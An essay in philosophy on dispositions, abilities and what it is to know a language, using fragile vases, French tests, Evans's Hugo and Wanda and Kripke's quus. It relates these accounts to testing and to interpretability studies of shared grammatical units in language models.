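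| Reading an editorial | succeeds | fails | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| Writing to a bank | succeeds | fails | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| Taking an order by telephone | fails | succeeds | 1/6 | 0.30 |
| Following a joke at work | fails | succeeds | 1/6 | 0.30 |

A person's score is the sum of the weights of the cases where they succeed. With equal weights, the student scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and the cook scores 0.50. With the kitchen weights, the student scores 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40 and the cook scores 0.25 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.85. If the suitable proportion is 0.6, switching from equal weights to the kitchen weights changes who counts as knowing French from the student to the cook, although neither person's French has changed.

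Changing the weights can reverse the order because each of them succeeds in some cases where the other fails. By contrast, no choice of weights could make Ming score higher for fragility than the more delicate Meissen, because every blow that breaks Ming would also break Meissen.

The word "would" in the analysis is still a problem when outcomes are a matter of chance. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking whenever someone drops it. Because it also has a 1% chance of surviving each drop, it survives in some of the closest worlds, so "it would break" is false in every case. The proportion of cases where it would break is therefore zero, although the object is plainly fragile. By the same reasoning, a fluent French speaker with a small random chance of a slip in every sentence would count as knowing no French.

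Manley and Wasserman suggest using "would probably" for such objects. Vetter objects that context must then set two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be within a case and another for how many such cases there must be. She prefers to make each case so specific that it includes its own outcome. A case is then a *centred world*, a complete possible world together with an object and a time in it. The object either breaks in that case or doesn't, so context only has to set the threshold for how many cases there must be.

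Vetter also finds "suitable" too elastic. She supposes that a typical fragile glass breaks in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman's own example, Fred, counts as disposed to become violent in the evening although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. Some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A loquacious person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so Manley and Wasserman count every situation as a case for loquacity. If fragility works the same way, the cases include those where the glass stands safely in a cupboard, and it may break in fewer than 1% of all cases. If the suitable proportion can lie almost anywhere between none and all, it does little to explain what disposition words have in common.

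### Manifestation without a stimulus

Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* identifies each disposition by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus. On her view, having a disposition depends on what the thing can do, so a fragile vase is one that can break easily.

Some of Vetter's evidence comes from language. Words such as "soluble", "transmissible" and "irascible" name a manifestation and end in some form of "-able", and dictionaries define them with phrases such as "capable of" and "easily", not with conditionals. Philosophers largely invented the formula "disposed to … if …". In a 425-million-word corpus of American English, Vetter found 226 relevant uses of "disposed to". Only five interacted with an "if" and one with a "when", and none ascribed a lasting tendency to a concrete inanimate object. This weakens arguments that rest on how "disposed to" sounds, though it can't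 show what kind of property fragility is.

Possibility avoids the trouble with disjunctive stimuli. The conditional "if someone stressed the vase, it would break" failed because the vase might survive one kind of stress, such as a move to a warmer room. "The vase can break" requires only that it breaks in some case. Cases where it survives don't refute the claim, and every breaking supports it, whether the cause was a spoon, a soprano or a change of temperature. Possibility also distributes over "or":

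It is possible that p or q if and only if it is possible that p or it is possible that q.

So a true claim about what the vase can do stays true when we add another cause of breaking to the list.

But nearly everything can break, including steel bridges, so "easily" needs a definition. Vetter considers defining it as breaking in some world close to a normal one. The concrete block rules this out, because it could land on its weak corner in an ordinary fall. She therefore also counts cases. One thing is more fragile than another if it breaks in more of them, and a thing is fragile if it ranks high enough in the resulting order. The thing's internal make-up stays the same across the cases while its surroundings vary as much as possible, so packing it in a padded box doesn't change the result.

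On this view, the proportion of cases required is always low, somewhere between "at least one" and "a few", but it differs from word to word. Breaking once proves that a thing was breakable, and a single infection proves that a disease is transmissible. But one episode is not enough to show that a thing is fragile, that a person is irascible, or that someone can speak French.

In *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions*, Bird (2020) argues that dispositions need stimuli after all. He imagines a fragile glass packed in polystyrene inside a guarded, shock-proof vault. The glass is in no danger of breaking, so in one sense it could not easily break. It is still fragile because very little force would snap its stem, and that force is a stimulus. In *Replies*, Vetter (2020) answers that the vault is part of the glass's surroundings, which vary from case to case, so the glass breaks in as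 many cases as an identical one on a table.

Bird's other argument is harder to answer. Mass and electric charge both manifest as a force. If manifestations alone distinguished dispositions, mass and charge would be the same disposition, which they are not. On the usual account, they differ in their stimuli. Vetter responds by including the stimulus in the manifestation, so that charge manifests as exerting-a-force-if-near-another-charge. She treats phobias similarly. Claustrophobia and acrophobia both involve anxiety, but claustrophobia manifests as being made anxious by an enclosed room, and acrophobia as being made anxious by a height.

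Bird comments that this seems to reintroduce stimuli covertly. He adds that it damages one of the view's attractions, explaining what is possible by what things are disposed to do. A particle that can exert-a-force-if-near-a-charge can exert a force only if it can also be near a charge, and that second possibility needs its own explanation. Vetter admits that she has no full solution. One of her suggestions is to build causes, instead of conditionals, into the manifestations of physical properties, as she does with phobias.

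Understanding a language is an everyday example of Bird's point. Suppose one dinner guest understands only French and another only Dutch, and each passes the salt when asked in that language. Both do the same thing, so we can tell which language each understands only from the request. Vetter can describe the French speaker's manifestation as caused by a French request, but this description still mentions the request.

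### Infinitely many cases

Both accounts use proportions, which are hard to define when there are infinitely many cases. The philosopher Romy Jaster meets the same difficulty in her own account of abilities, in *Agents' Abilities* (2020). She considers all the possible situations in which her muscles are as they are and she intends to jump. Even the length of her hair can vary continuously across these situations, so there are infinitely many of them, including infinitely many in which she does jump. Comparing the sizes of the two sets doesn't help, because an infinite set can have as many members as a part of itself. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since every whole number can be paired with its double.

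Manley and Wasserman point out that on a line from 1 to 100 metres, the stretch from 1 to 2 is in an obvious sense smaller than the stretch from 2 to 100, although each contains infinitely many points. Infinite sets of cases could be compared by length in the same way, but the result depends on which quantity someone chooses to measure. Suppose a cup breaks if it hits the floor at 5 metres per second or more, and consider all falls that end at speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Measured by speed, the cup breaks in half of the range. Ignoring air resistance, the height of a fall is proportional to the square of the final speed, so measured by height, the cup survives only the lowest (5/10)² = 1/4 of the range and breaks in the other three quarters. Nothing about the cup makes either 50% or 75% the correct figure.

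Manley and Wasserman mention a measure from physics and objective probabilities, but doubt that either will work. Jaster hopes to measure regions of possible situations by how similar the situations are to one another, which requires a suitable standard of similarity. If this failed, Jaster would use probabilities instead.

Vetter replaces the infinite set with a finite one, chosen to make the surroundings as varied as possible. She also thinks variety affects how irascible a person is. Suppose Ann loses her temper whenever someone shouts at her, and only then, while Betty loses hers at some shouts, some stares, some polite requests to wait and some missing desserts. Even if they get angry in about the same proportion of cases, she judges Betty more irascible because more kinds of things can anger her. Vetter accepts that several finite sets may be equally varied, and requires only that they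 agree wherever people have firm intuitions.

In *Replies*, Vetter adds that proportions were only ever a formal model of degrees. People can tell which of two things is more fragile without a measure, and the model has to fit their judgements. This is a fair reply for cups and bridges, but it helps less with the student and the cook, because people who disagree about which of them knows more French have no shared judgement for a measure to fit.

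A tester has to choose the weights anyway, because drawing cases at random requires a probability for each case. These probabilities are the *test distribution*. The student's expected share of successes is 0.67 if the tester draws from the six French cases with equal probability, and 0.40 if the tester uses the kitchen weights as probabilities. In general, the expected score on a randomly drawn test equals the proportion of successes weighted by the test distribution.

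What the result means therefore depends partly on the distribution chosen. More questions from the same distribution would narrow the confidence interval, the range of scores that the results leave plausible, around 0.67, but they would not show that the relevant score for a restaurant is 0.40. A university and a restaurant could test the same student carefully, reach opposite verdicts, and both be right about what they tested. The meaning also depends on the pass mark, which fixes the suitable proportion. A certificate that reads only "knows French" omits both the distribution and the pass mark.

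### Trying and succeeding

The cases so far have included people, but the accounts treat a speaker much like a vase. A speaker can also try to do something, and the *conditional analysis of ability*, which goes back to G. E. Moore in 1912, relies on this:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

Masks are one problem for the conditional analysis, because someone who can do a handstand may fail on a rocking boat. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also discuss people who cannot try. A woman in a coma cannot raise her arm, but if she tried to, she would no longer be in the coma and her arm would go up. A man with a severe phobia cannot bring himself to try to touch a spider, but if he did try, he would not have the phobia and would touch the spider. The conditional is true of both people, so the analysis credits them with abilities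 they lack.

Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin replace the conditional with a disposition, so that an ability is roughly a disposition to do something when one tries. This handles the rocking boat, because masking a disposition does not remove it. Fara handles the coma by holding that nothing has a disposition whose stimulus cannot occur. But then a rubber ball nailed to a wall would have no disposition to bounce when dropped, which is hard to believe, because the rubber is as springy as before. Vihvelin says an ability can be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to one's desires, and that the woman may lack some of these.

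Vetter and Jaster answer Vihvelin with a modified example, in which the coma prevents the woman from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would lead from one to another. She keeps all the dispositions involved in adding 279 and 315 in her head, yet there is a good sense in which she cannot add them.

Vetter and Jaster also describe abilities without the matching disposition. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he almost always fails when he tries, and they think a disposition would have to be more reliable than that. Trying may also be the wrong trigger, since someone who knows French may understand a conversation while trying not to overhear it. Defining an ability as a disposition to do something successfully, when one does it at all, would give everyone the ability to run 100 metres in five seconds, since anyone who did so would have done so successfully.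 They conclude that abilities are not simply a kind of disposition.

The coma case is less of a problem for knowing French than for raising an arm. Vetter and Jaster accept that the woman in the coma keeps her ability in another good sense. That sense is the one that matters for a language certificate, which stays valid while its holder is unconscious. Bolt's case is more relevant to testing because it shows that a person can have an ability and fail nearly every test of it.

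Plain possibility doesn't capture ability either, as Anthony Kenny argued in 1976 with two examples that Jaster discusses. A hopeless darts player who hits the bull's eye once in a lifetime shows that it is possible for him to hit it, but not that he has the ability to. Possibility also distributes over "or", which was an advantage with vases, but ability doesn't. Someone facing a pack of face-down cards has the ability to draw a red or black card, since every card is one or the other. It doesn't follow that she has the ability to draw a red one, or the ability to draw a black one. Likewise, a player who can hit the dartboard can hit some square millimetre of it, but may not be able to hit any particular one.

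On Jaster's own account, the *success view*, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high weighted proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. For a general ability, the relevant situations keep the agent's stable features fixed and vary the rest. For a specific ability, they also keep fixed some facts about the occasion, such as a broken leg. The required proportion depends on context, so a player who hits the bull's eye once in a hundred throws usually doesn't count as able to hit it, but may in some contexts.

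This view gives the right result for Kenny's darts player, whose proportion of successes is tiny. Someone who intends to draw a red card from a pack of 52 succeeds in 26 cases, as does someone who intends to draw a black card, while someone who intends to draw a red or black card always succeeds. If the threshold is above 50%, the person drawing has only the ability to draw a red or black card. But Bolt succeeds far less than half the time and still has his ability, so the threshold must be much lower for him than for her. The proportions alone don't distinguish his rare successes, which seem due to skill, from hers, which seem due to luck because anyone else would draw red just as often.

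The success view also distinguishes two ways of being unable to raise an arm. Someone in a straitjacket can intend to raise it but never succeeds, so the proportion is zero. With the coma held fixed, there are no situations in which the woman intends to raise her arm, so the proportion is 0/0, which is undefined. Jaster therefore denies the ability in both cases. For abilities that don't depend on intentions, such as hearing, she counts situations with a trigger to which the behaviour would be a successful response. For understanding French, the trigger would be someone speaking it.

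In this book, unlike in the earlier paper with Vetter, Jaster concludes that abilities which depend only on the agent's internal make-up are dispositions for success. She can say this because she now analyses dispositions, like abilities, in terms of a sufficient proportion of cases, which can be low. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliable a disposition has to be.

Counting only the situations in which a person intends to succeed affects how an examiner should mark a French exam. Suppose a candidate answers 27 of the first 30 questions well, then faints and leaves the last 10 blank. He scores 67.5% on all 40 questions and 90% on the 30 he attempted. The higher score is the better guide to his French if the last ten questions were much like the others. If he had instead skipped ten questions because they looked too hard, 90% would overstate his ability.

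## What makes many tracks one disposition, and the case of knowing a language

A ceramic vase would break if struck, and it would break if filled with boiling water. Both facts belong to its fragility. The vase would also cast a shadow if lit by a lamp, but nobody treats breaking when struck and casting a shadow when lit as two tracks of one disposition. All three conditionals are true of the vase, so their truth alone cannot explain why only the two about breaking belong together.

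Lowe asked the same question about the electron's tendencies to repel and to attract. Sungho Choi raises it against Vetter in *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025), objecting that her discussion does not address when two apparently unrelated dispositions are sub-tracks of the same disposition, and that this omission has devastating consequences for it.

Vetter's definition of a multi-track disposition seems to presuppose which tracks belong together. To check whether one conditional adequately characterises fragility, we must already know which breakings count as manifestations of it. Her view that manifestations alone distinguish dispositions suggests a partial answer to what groups the tracks, since a blow and boiling water both lead to breaking. But it doesn't help with Ryle's hard object, whose manifestations differ, since it resists a push, makes a sharp sound when struck and bounces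 a rubber ball.

What makes many tracks one disposition affects what a test of one track shows about another. A potter who sees a vase crack under a light tap has some reason to think similar vases would crack if filled with boiling water, but learns nothing about the shadows they cast.

### A shared causal basis

One answer is that tracks belong to one disposition when the same internal state explains them all. A ceramic vase contains many tiny cracks. A blow strains the material around them, and so does boiling water, which heats the wall unevenly and makes some parts expand more than others. The cracks don't help explain why the vase casts a shadow, so on this view casting a shadow isn't part of the same disposition.

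In *The Material Mind*, Kistler describes several properties that each give a thing more than one disposition. A body's mass disposes it to accelerate by a certain amount when a force acts on it and to attract other bodies. The high temperature of a flammable gas disposes it to be at a certain pressure and to explode. Kistler therefore distinguishes a dispositional property, such as temperature, from the dispositions it gives a thing.

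Grouping dispositions by a shared basis can also count two as one. The gas's pressure and its tendency to explode both depend on its temperature. Hot air has pressure too but does not explode, and most people would call pressure and explosiveness two dispositions.

A disposition would cover too few objects if they all had to share the same basis. Glass, old parchment and a wooden chair can all be fragile, though they break for different reasons. As with Friend and Kimpton-Nye's sleeping drugs, different internal states can underlie the same disposition. This suggests that to be fragile is to have some state or other that plays the right causal role. But unrelated states in one object might then each play part of that role. Suppose a restorer mends a brittle clay bowl with wax. A knock would break the clay and heat would melt the wax, so the bowl would fall apart either way, but the restorer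 could not learn how it responds to heat by knocking an identical bowl.

### One function for all the cases

Another answer looks at the pattern of responses instead of the state behind them. Tracks belong together if one rule gives the right manifestation for every stimulus. Coulomb's law is such a rule for electric charge:

F = k × e × Q / r²

Here e is the particle's charge, Q is another charge, r is the distance between them, and k is a constant. This one equation covers every track, as Newton's law does for mass.

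Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish two ways a disposition can be multi-track. Charge is *conjunctively* multi-track, because every particle with charge e satisfies the same long list of conditionals. Fragility is also *disjunctively* multi-track, because different fragile things satisfy different conditionals, as Ming and Meissen do. In outline, their analysis holds that a thing has a disposition to a certain degree if and only if the manifestation depends on the stimulus through a particular function. They point out that many sciences supply such functions, including Ohm's law for electrical conductivity and an equation for the price elasticity of a commodity.

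They also give a toy function for fragility. Let S be the stress on an object, from 0 for none through 1 for a bump and 3 for a hit to 6 for being pulverised. Let B be how badly it breaks, from 0 for not at all through 1 for a chip and 3 for a fracture to 6 for turning into plasma. F is 1 if the object is fragile and 0 if it is not:

B = F × S

A hit therefore fractures a fragile object and leaves a sturdy one whole. No single equation of this kind fits all real fragile things, so Friend and Kimpton-Nye suggest allowing a range of functions, all of which assign more breaking to more stress. This excludes oobleck, a mixture of cornstarch and water that flows under moderate pressure and resists a sharp blow. Oobleck may well go through the same range of stresses and breakings as a fragile object, but it pairs them differently because it breaks less easily under some of the greater stresses.

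Blows and boiling water both produce mechanical stress inside the vase, so one function from internal stress to breaking could cover both, even though force is measured in newtons and temperature in degrees. Finding that function takes some knowledge of what happens inside the vase, so in this case the two answers support each other. No comparable quantity connects breaking with casting a shadow.

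The difficulty is that a function, in mathematics, is any assignment of one output to each input, so even "break if struck, cast a shadow if lit" describes one. A machine that keeps every answer in a lookup table also computes a function. The function must therefore be simpler than the list it replaces, but it is hard to say how much simpler. In defence of their analysis, Friend and Kimpton-Nye make the related point that a concise equation, unlike the endless list of exclusions they rejected, can stand for infinitely many conditionals, and a mind could still use it unconsciously.

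### One word and nothing more

The tracks may also have nothing in common except our habit of using one word for them. Ellis and Lierse came close to this view about fragile vases and fragile ecosystems, which people class together only because both need careful handling. Gardeners similarly call any plant they don't want a "weed", and finding that one weed is poisonous gives little evidence about whether another is.

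If "knows French" were such a word, success at reading would be no reason in itself to expect success at speaking. It could still be a good predictor, since most pupils who read French well also speak it, having been taught both. But a historian who learned French from seventeenth-century letters may read it perfectly and be unable to order lunch. An examiner who tests only reading, and assumes the historian is like most pupils, will misjudge what the historian can do.

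These answers need not conflict, because what unites the tracks may differ from one word to another. A single function unites the tracks of charge. Internal cracks largely unite the ways a single vase can break, but perhaps only the word "fragile" connects the vase with an ecosystem. For knowing French, the answer depends largely on what is going on inside the people who know it.

### Is knowing a language an ability?

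Ryle explained knowing French by what a person would do on hearing or reading it, and other philosophers have explicitly called knowing a language an ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes Anthony Kenny, who held that knowing a language is being able to speak it, understand it and perhaps read it, and Michael Devitt, who calls it "knowledge-how not knowledge-that". Michael Dummett described a theory of meaning as a theoretical account of a practical ability, although he also thought that speakers implicitly know what the theory states.

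One argument for the ability view is that the alternative looks circular. If understanding English consisted in knowing statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", a speaker would already need to understand a language to grasp them. Opponents can reply that the mind holds these statements in an inner code, which nobody has to learn the way they learn English.

Chomsky's best-known argument against the ability view is a thought experiment from 1980, which Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, sets out in detail. A man who knows English suffers a brain injury. It leaves the language centres intact but prevents him from using them to speak, to understand or even to think. Later the effects wear off, and he can use English again without hearing any more of it in the meantime. Chomsky reasons as follows:

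1. During the injury, the man has no ability to use English.
2. During the injury, he still knows English.
3. So knowing English is not the same as having the ability to use it.

In 1984 Kenny replied by accepting step 2 and rejecting step 1. Kenny held that the man keeps his ability to use English and has only temporarily lost the power to exercise it. The injury masks a general ability, as in the cases of the packed glass and the frightened candidate. Chomsky answered in 1988 that an ability nobody can exercise is not what people ordinarily mean by "ability". He thought philosophers had invented a new concept with all the properties of knowledge and then announced that knowledge was an ability.

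Tsohatzidis defends Kenny with the example of sleep. Footballers and conductors cannot exercise their skills while asleep, but nobody thinks they lose those skills every night, so Kenny's distinction between having an ability and being able to exercise it is ordinary.

This seems right, but it doesn't explain why we should compare the injured man to a sleeper rather than to someone who has forgotten English. The usual sign is that he recovers without lessons, but that sign could mislead. Suppose the injury had destroyed his language centres, and new tissue later grew in exactly the same pattern by coincidence. He would behave just as Chomsky's patient does before, during and after the injury, but it would be natural to say that he had lost his English and gained it again. The original patient's ability was merely masked, because the structures behind it survived. Kenny's reply therefore works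 best when it appeals to a causal basis, which Ryle had hoped to leave out of the account. Once it does, much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call the patient's condition "ability" or only "knowledge".

Tsohatzidis also adapts the thought experiment to argue against Chomsky. A baby with English-speaking parents suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth that stops it from using any language, even in thought, and it dies at ten without recovering. The child plainly never knew English, and Tsohatzidis concludes that we cannot ascribe knowledge of a language without referring to behaviour that displays it. A defender of Chomsky could reply that a child who never understood a sentence probably never formed the structures that the injured adult had. The example would be stronger evidence against Chomsky if the child had those structures and still did not know English.

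### A hundred dispositions or twenty

Surviving structures can differ even between two people who agree on every sentence of a language, as the philosopher Gareth Evans showed in 1981. Wright (1986) goes through his example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Evans's language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). A sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *aF* means that John is bald.

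There are at least two ways to write down what all the sentences mean. One is a list of 100 statements, one for each sentence. The other needs only 21 statements: ten for what the names stand for, ten for what the predicates mean, and one rule for combining them. The rule is that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. Both give the same meanings for the 100 sentences.

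Suppose one speaker, Hugo, has a separate disposition for each of the 100 sentences, and another, Wanda, has one for each of the 20 words. Evans used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Two of Wanda's states therefore take part in each of her responses, and her state for *a* helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences that contain *a*.

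| | Hugo | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states | 100 | 20 |
| Score on all 100 sentences | 100 | 100 |
| Fewest sentences needed to learn the language | 100 | 10 |
| Sentences lost with one state | 1 | 10 |

If Wanda already knows how names and predicates combine, she can learn the language from ten sentences that pair each name with a different predicate. Those ten contain every word, so she can work out the other 90. Hugo has to learn each sentence separately. If illness destroys one of his states, he loses one sentence, whereas Wanda loses ten if it destroys her state for *a*. If it also destroys her state for *F*, she loses 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 in total, because *aF* contains both words.

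A test of all 100 sentences cannot distinguish Hugo from Wanda, but the difference matters if the examiner has time for only ten. If Wanda understands ten sentences that together contain every word, she has all the states she needs to understand the rest. Hugo could give the same ten answers and understand none of the others. To tell them apart, the examiner needs evidence from outside the test, such as how the speaker learned the language or which sentences they have forgotten.

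The example also complicates the idea that one internal state unites all the tracks of a disposition, because Wanda has no single state for the whole language. *aF* and *bG* have no underlying state in common, but *aG* shares one with each, so the sentences form a network. This seems a more realistic picture of French than a single state behind every conversation, and it explains why a speaker might lack a few words but still know the rest.

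Evans did not think Wanda believes the 21 statements. As Wright explains, a belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes a food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from their family, or take a little each day to build up resistance. A rat that once got sick from the food merely avoids it. Evans thought a speaker's grasp of a single word is more like the rat's state, because speakers use that grasp only to speak and understand.

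Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be significant, but doubts that it supports Evans's conclusion. Wright argues that one could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single brain state helps to explain the response to every sentence containing *a*. That would capture the causal structure without claiming that speakers have anything corresponding to a statement about what *a* means. Wright also points out that Evans has 21 statements but only 20 states, because there is no separate disposition for the rule of combination. Evans also defines understanding a name partly in terms of understanding predicates, and vice versa, which Wright finds uncomfortably circular. These are serious problems for a theory of what speakers know, but they matter less to an examiner, since on either description Wanda's responses share states and Hugo's do not.

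Patterns of loss can mislead, though. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about this debate, describes a case that the philosopher Martin Davies devised. Like Hugo, the speaker in this case stores 100 separate meanings, but in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depends on two kinds of nutrient. When a supply fails, a whole row or column can be lost at once. The speaker then loses sentences in the same pattern as Wanda, despite having learned each one individually.

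Davies therefore also looked at how speakers revise what they know. If someone tells Wanda that *a* names Harry after all, she will understand all ten sentences with *a* differently, whereas correcting one cell in the grid would change only one sentence. The post questions whether this is enough, since someone might invent a similar case in which cells change together for reasons unrelated to what they store.

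### Two grammars for the same sentences

Evans's language is finite, so an examiner could test all of it. W. V. Quine raised the problem for a language with infinitely many sentences. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and a more streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The grammars are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning they count the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. One school in Denmark teaches boys English with the Latin-style grammar, and another uses Jespersen's. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, but each guides only the boys who were taught it.

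We know which grammar guides which boys because we know which school they went to. Native speakers learned English without a textbook, and most could not state its rules. Quine challenged Chomsky to say what it could mean for one of two equivalent grammars to guide such speakers when both fit everything they say. Perhaps neither grammar guides them, just as a cyclist need not know the laws of physics that describe how he takes a corner. Tsohatzidis points out that some models of the brain produce behaviour that fits a set of rules without using any representation of those rules.

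Evidence of the kind Evans proposed gives a partial answer. Suppose one grammar covers questions and relative clauses with a single rule and an equivalent grammar uses two. If speakers who lose one construction usually lose the other, that is some evidence for a shared mechanism, and so for the single-rule grammar. It is not conclusive because, as Wright says, nothing guarantees that each statement in a theory corresponds to exactly one state of the brain. Two equivalent grammars might also predict the same pattern of loss, and then we could not use this evidence to choose between them.

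### Grammar inside language models

Researchers can switch off chosen parts of a language model, or copy part of its internal state from one sentence to another, while with human speakers they must mostly wait for injuries to see which abilities are lost together. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, switched off parts of seven open models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets.

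They used a benchmark called BLiMP, which covers 67 features of English grammar with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "the boys are tired" and "the boys is tired". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Hugo and Wanda could both get a perfect score on this test, so the researchers also looked at the models' *units*, the individual numbers that each layer passes on. For each feature, they picked the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

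They did this separately for two halves of each set of pairs. On average across the models, 63% to 95% of the units picked out in one half were also picked out in the other, depending on the feature. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap was about 1%. The models therefore use many of the same units for different sentences that test the same feature, and in this respect they are more like Wanda than Hugo.

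Kryvosheieva and colleagues then set the selected units to zero and tested the models on pairs not used in the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units. This is evidence that the selected units contribute to the models' grammar, but the loss is far less complete than when Wanda loses a word. The average drop ranged from 0.76% in a DeepSeek model to 20.91% in one of Google's Gemma models. The rest of the ability may depend on other units, or other units may be able to take over.

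Some features shared many more units than others. English has several kinds of agreement, including subject and verb ("the boys are"), determiner and noun ("these boys"), and a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. For each of these three, the average overlap with the other kinds of agreement was between 15% and 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for features that do not involve agreement. Features in the benchmark's "quantifiers" category shared few units even with one another, though the units for each feature were much the same from one sentence to the next. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 features. Agreement is therefore partly unified in these models, while "English grammar" seems more like a name for many partly separate abilities.

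*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether a mechanism for one construction also works in another. In "I know who the man liked", "who" fills the place of the missing object after "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call the first pattern a *filler-gap* construction. It also occurs in relative clauses and in clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

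The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal state that carries the information that a gap is coming. The state is a long list of numbers. They took the state for a sentence with a gap and the state for one without, and copied across only the part along that direction:

new state = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the state for the sentence without a gap, s is the state for the sentence with one, and a is a direction found by training. The dot product measures how far a state extends along a. For example, suppose b is (3, 1), s is (7, 5), and a points along the second coordinate. The new state is then (3, 5), which keeps the first coordinate of b and takes the second from s. If the model now predicts that "I know that the man liked" will end there, the copied part has made it treat the sentence as having a gap.

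Boguraev and colleagues did this with seven filler-gap constructions in three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the direction on some constructions and tested it on others, with 400 test sentences for each. In single-clause sentences, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the constructions left out of training than on either of two controls, at every position tested. One control was subject–verb agreement, which has no gap. So the models handle different filler-gap constructions partly through the same mechanism.

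But the sharing was uneven. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, although that difference shouldn't affect the structure. It also didn't seem to extend from sentences with one clause to sentences with two. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which reviews these results, adds that mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions, such as questions, to rare ones, such as "The boy, the man liked."

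Evidence about learning is less favourable to shared mechanisms. Boguraev and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Howitt and others trained an older kind of language model on particular filler-gap constructions and found that it generalised little to different ones. Wanda would generalise better, because after meeting a word in one sentence she understands it in the other nine.

Together, the results favour Wanda over Hugo, with two qualifications. First, Evans gave Wanda a state for each word, while these experiments concern how words combine, which Evans covered with a single rule that had no state of its own. Second, the models' mechanisms are only partly shared, and more so within some families of constructions than others. A tester who has seen one of these models handle "the boys are" correctly therefore has better reason to expect it to get "these boys" right than to expect it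 to succeed with quantifiers.

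## Why finitely many answers fit incompatible dispositions

A tester who knows which internal parts a system reuses has some basis for predicting its untested answers. The tested answers alone provide less, because any finite list of them also fits dispositions that diverge on some later question. Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

### Plus and quus

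Suppose someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function called *quus*, or quaddition, that agrees with ordinary addition on all of those sums:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Now the person meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes a "bizarre" sceptic who asks why they are so sure that they meant plus by "+" in the past. If they meant quus, the answer in keeping with their past use is 5.

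In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) illustrate the two possibilities with Don, who means plus by "plus", and Van, who means quus by it.

| Question | Don | Van |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |
| 1,000 + 1 | 1,001 | 5 |

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums in which both numbers are between 0 and 56. A tester could ask Don and Van all of them and find no difference.

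The question 68 + 57 tells them apart, but the difficulty remains. If N is the largest number in any finite record of correct sums, the record also fits a function that adds numbers up to N and gives 5 for anything larger, as well as functions that give 6 or 7 instead. One more question can rule out any one of these rivals, but no finite number of questions can rule out all of them.

So far this is a problem about evidence. Don and Van have different dispositions, but the test hasn't reached the questions they would answer differently. Kripke's sceptic goes further and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), challenges the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. Kripke presented the argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

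The natural reply is that Don means plus because he is disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone asks. To assess it, we need to separate two claims:

- A person's past answers do not settle what they are disposed to answer.
- Everything a person is disposed to answer does not settle which rule they follow.

The 3,249 sums establish the claim about past answers. The claim about rules needs a separate argument, because the reply relies on dispositions that go beyond those answers.

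### A finite adder and an infinite rule

Kripke's main argument for the claim about rules is that people's dispositions are finite too. Addition covers all whole numbers, including those with ten billion digits. Reading out one such number at a digit per second would take more than 300 years. Don is not disposed to give the sum of two of them, because he would die first. So a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers Don could manage, and gives 5 for the rest, fits his dispositions as well as addition does.

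Handfield and Bird point out that infinitely many tracks alone don't cause this problem, since a fragile vase has infinitely many too. The blows that break a vase all fall within the range of what can happen to it, but sums get longer without limit.

Mistakes raise another problem. Suppose Don adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and answers 456 instead of 466. On the simple conditional analysis, he was disposed to answer 456. If his dispositions fix his rule, then 456 is correct under the rule he was following, and he could never make a mistake. Kripke also objects that a disposition explains what Don does answer, while a rule determines what he ought to answer. Handfield and Bird treat these as two aspects of one objection, at least when setting aside questions of justification.

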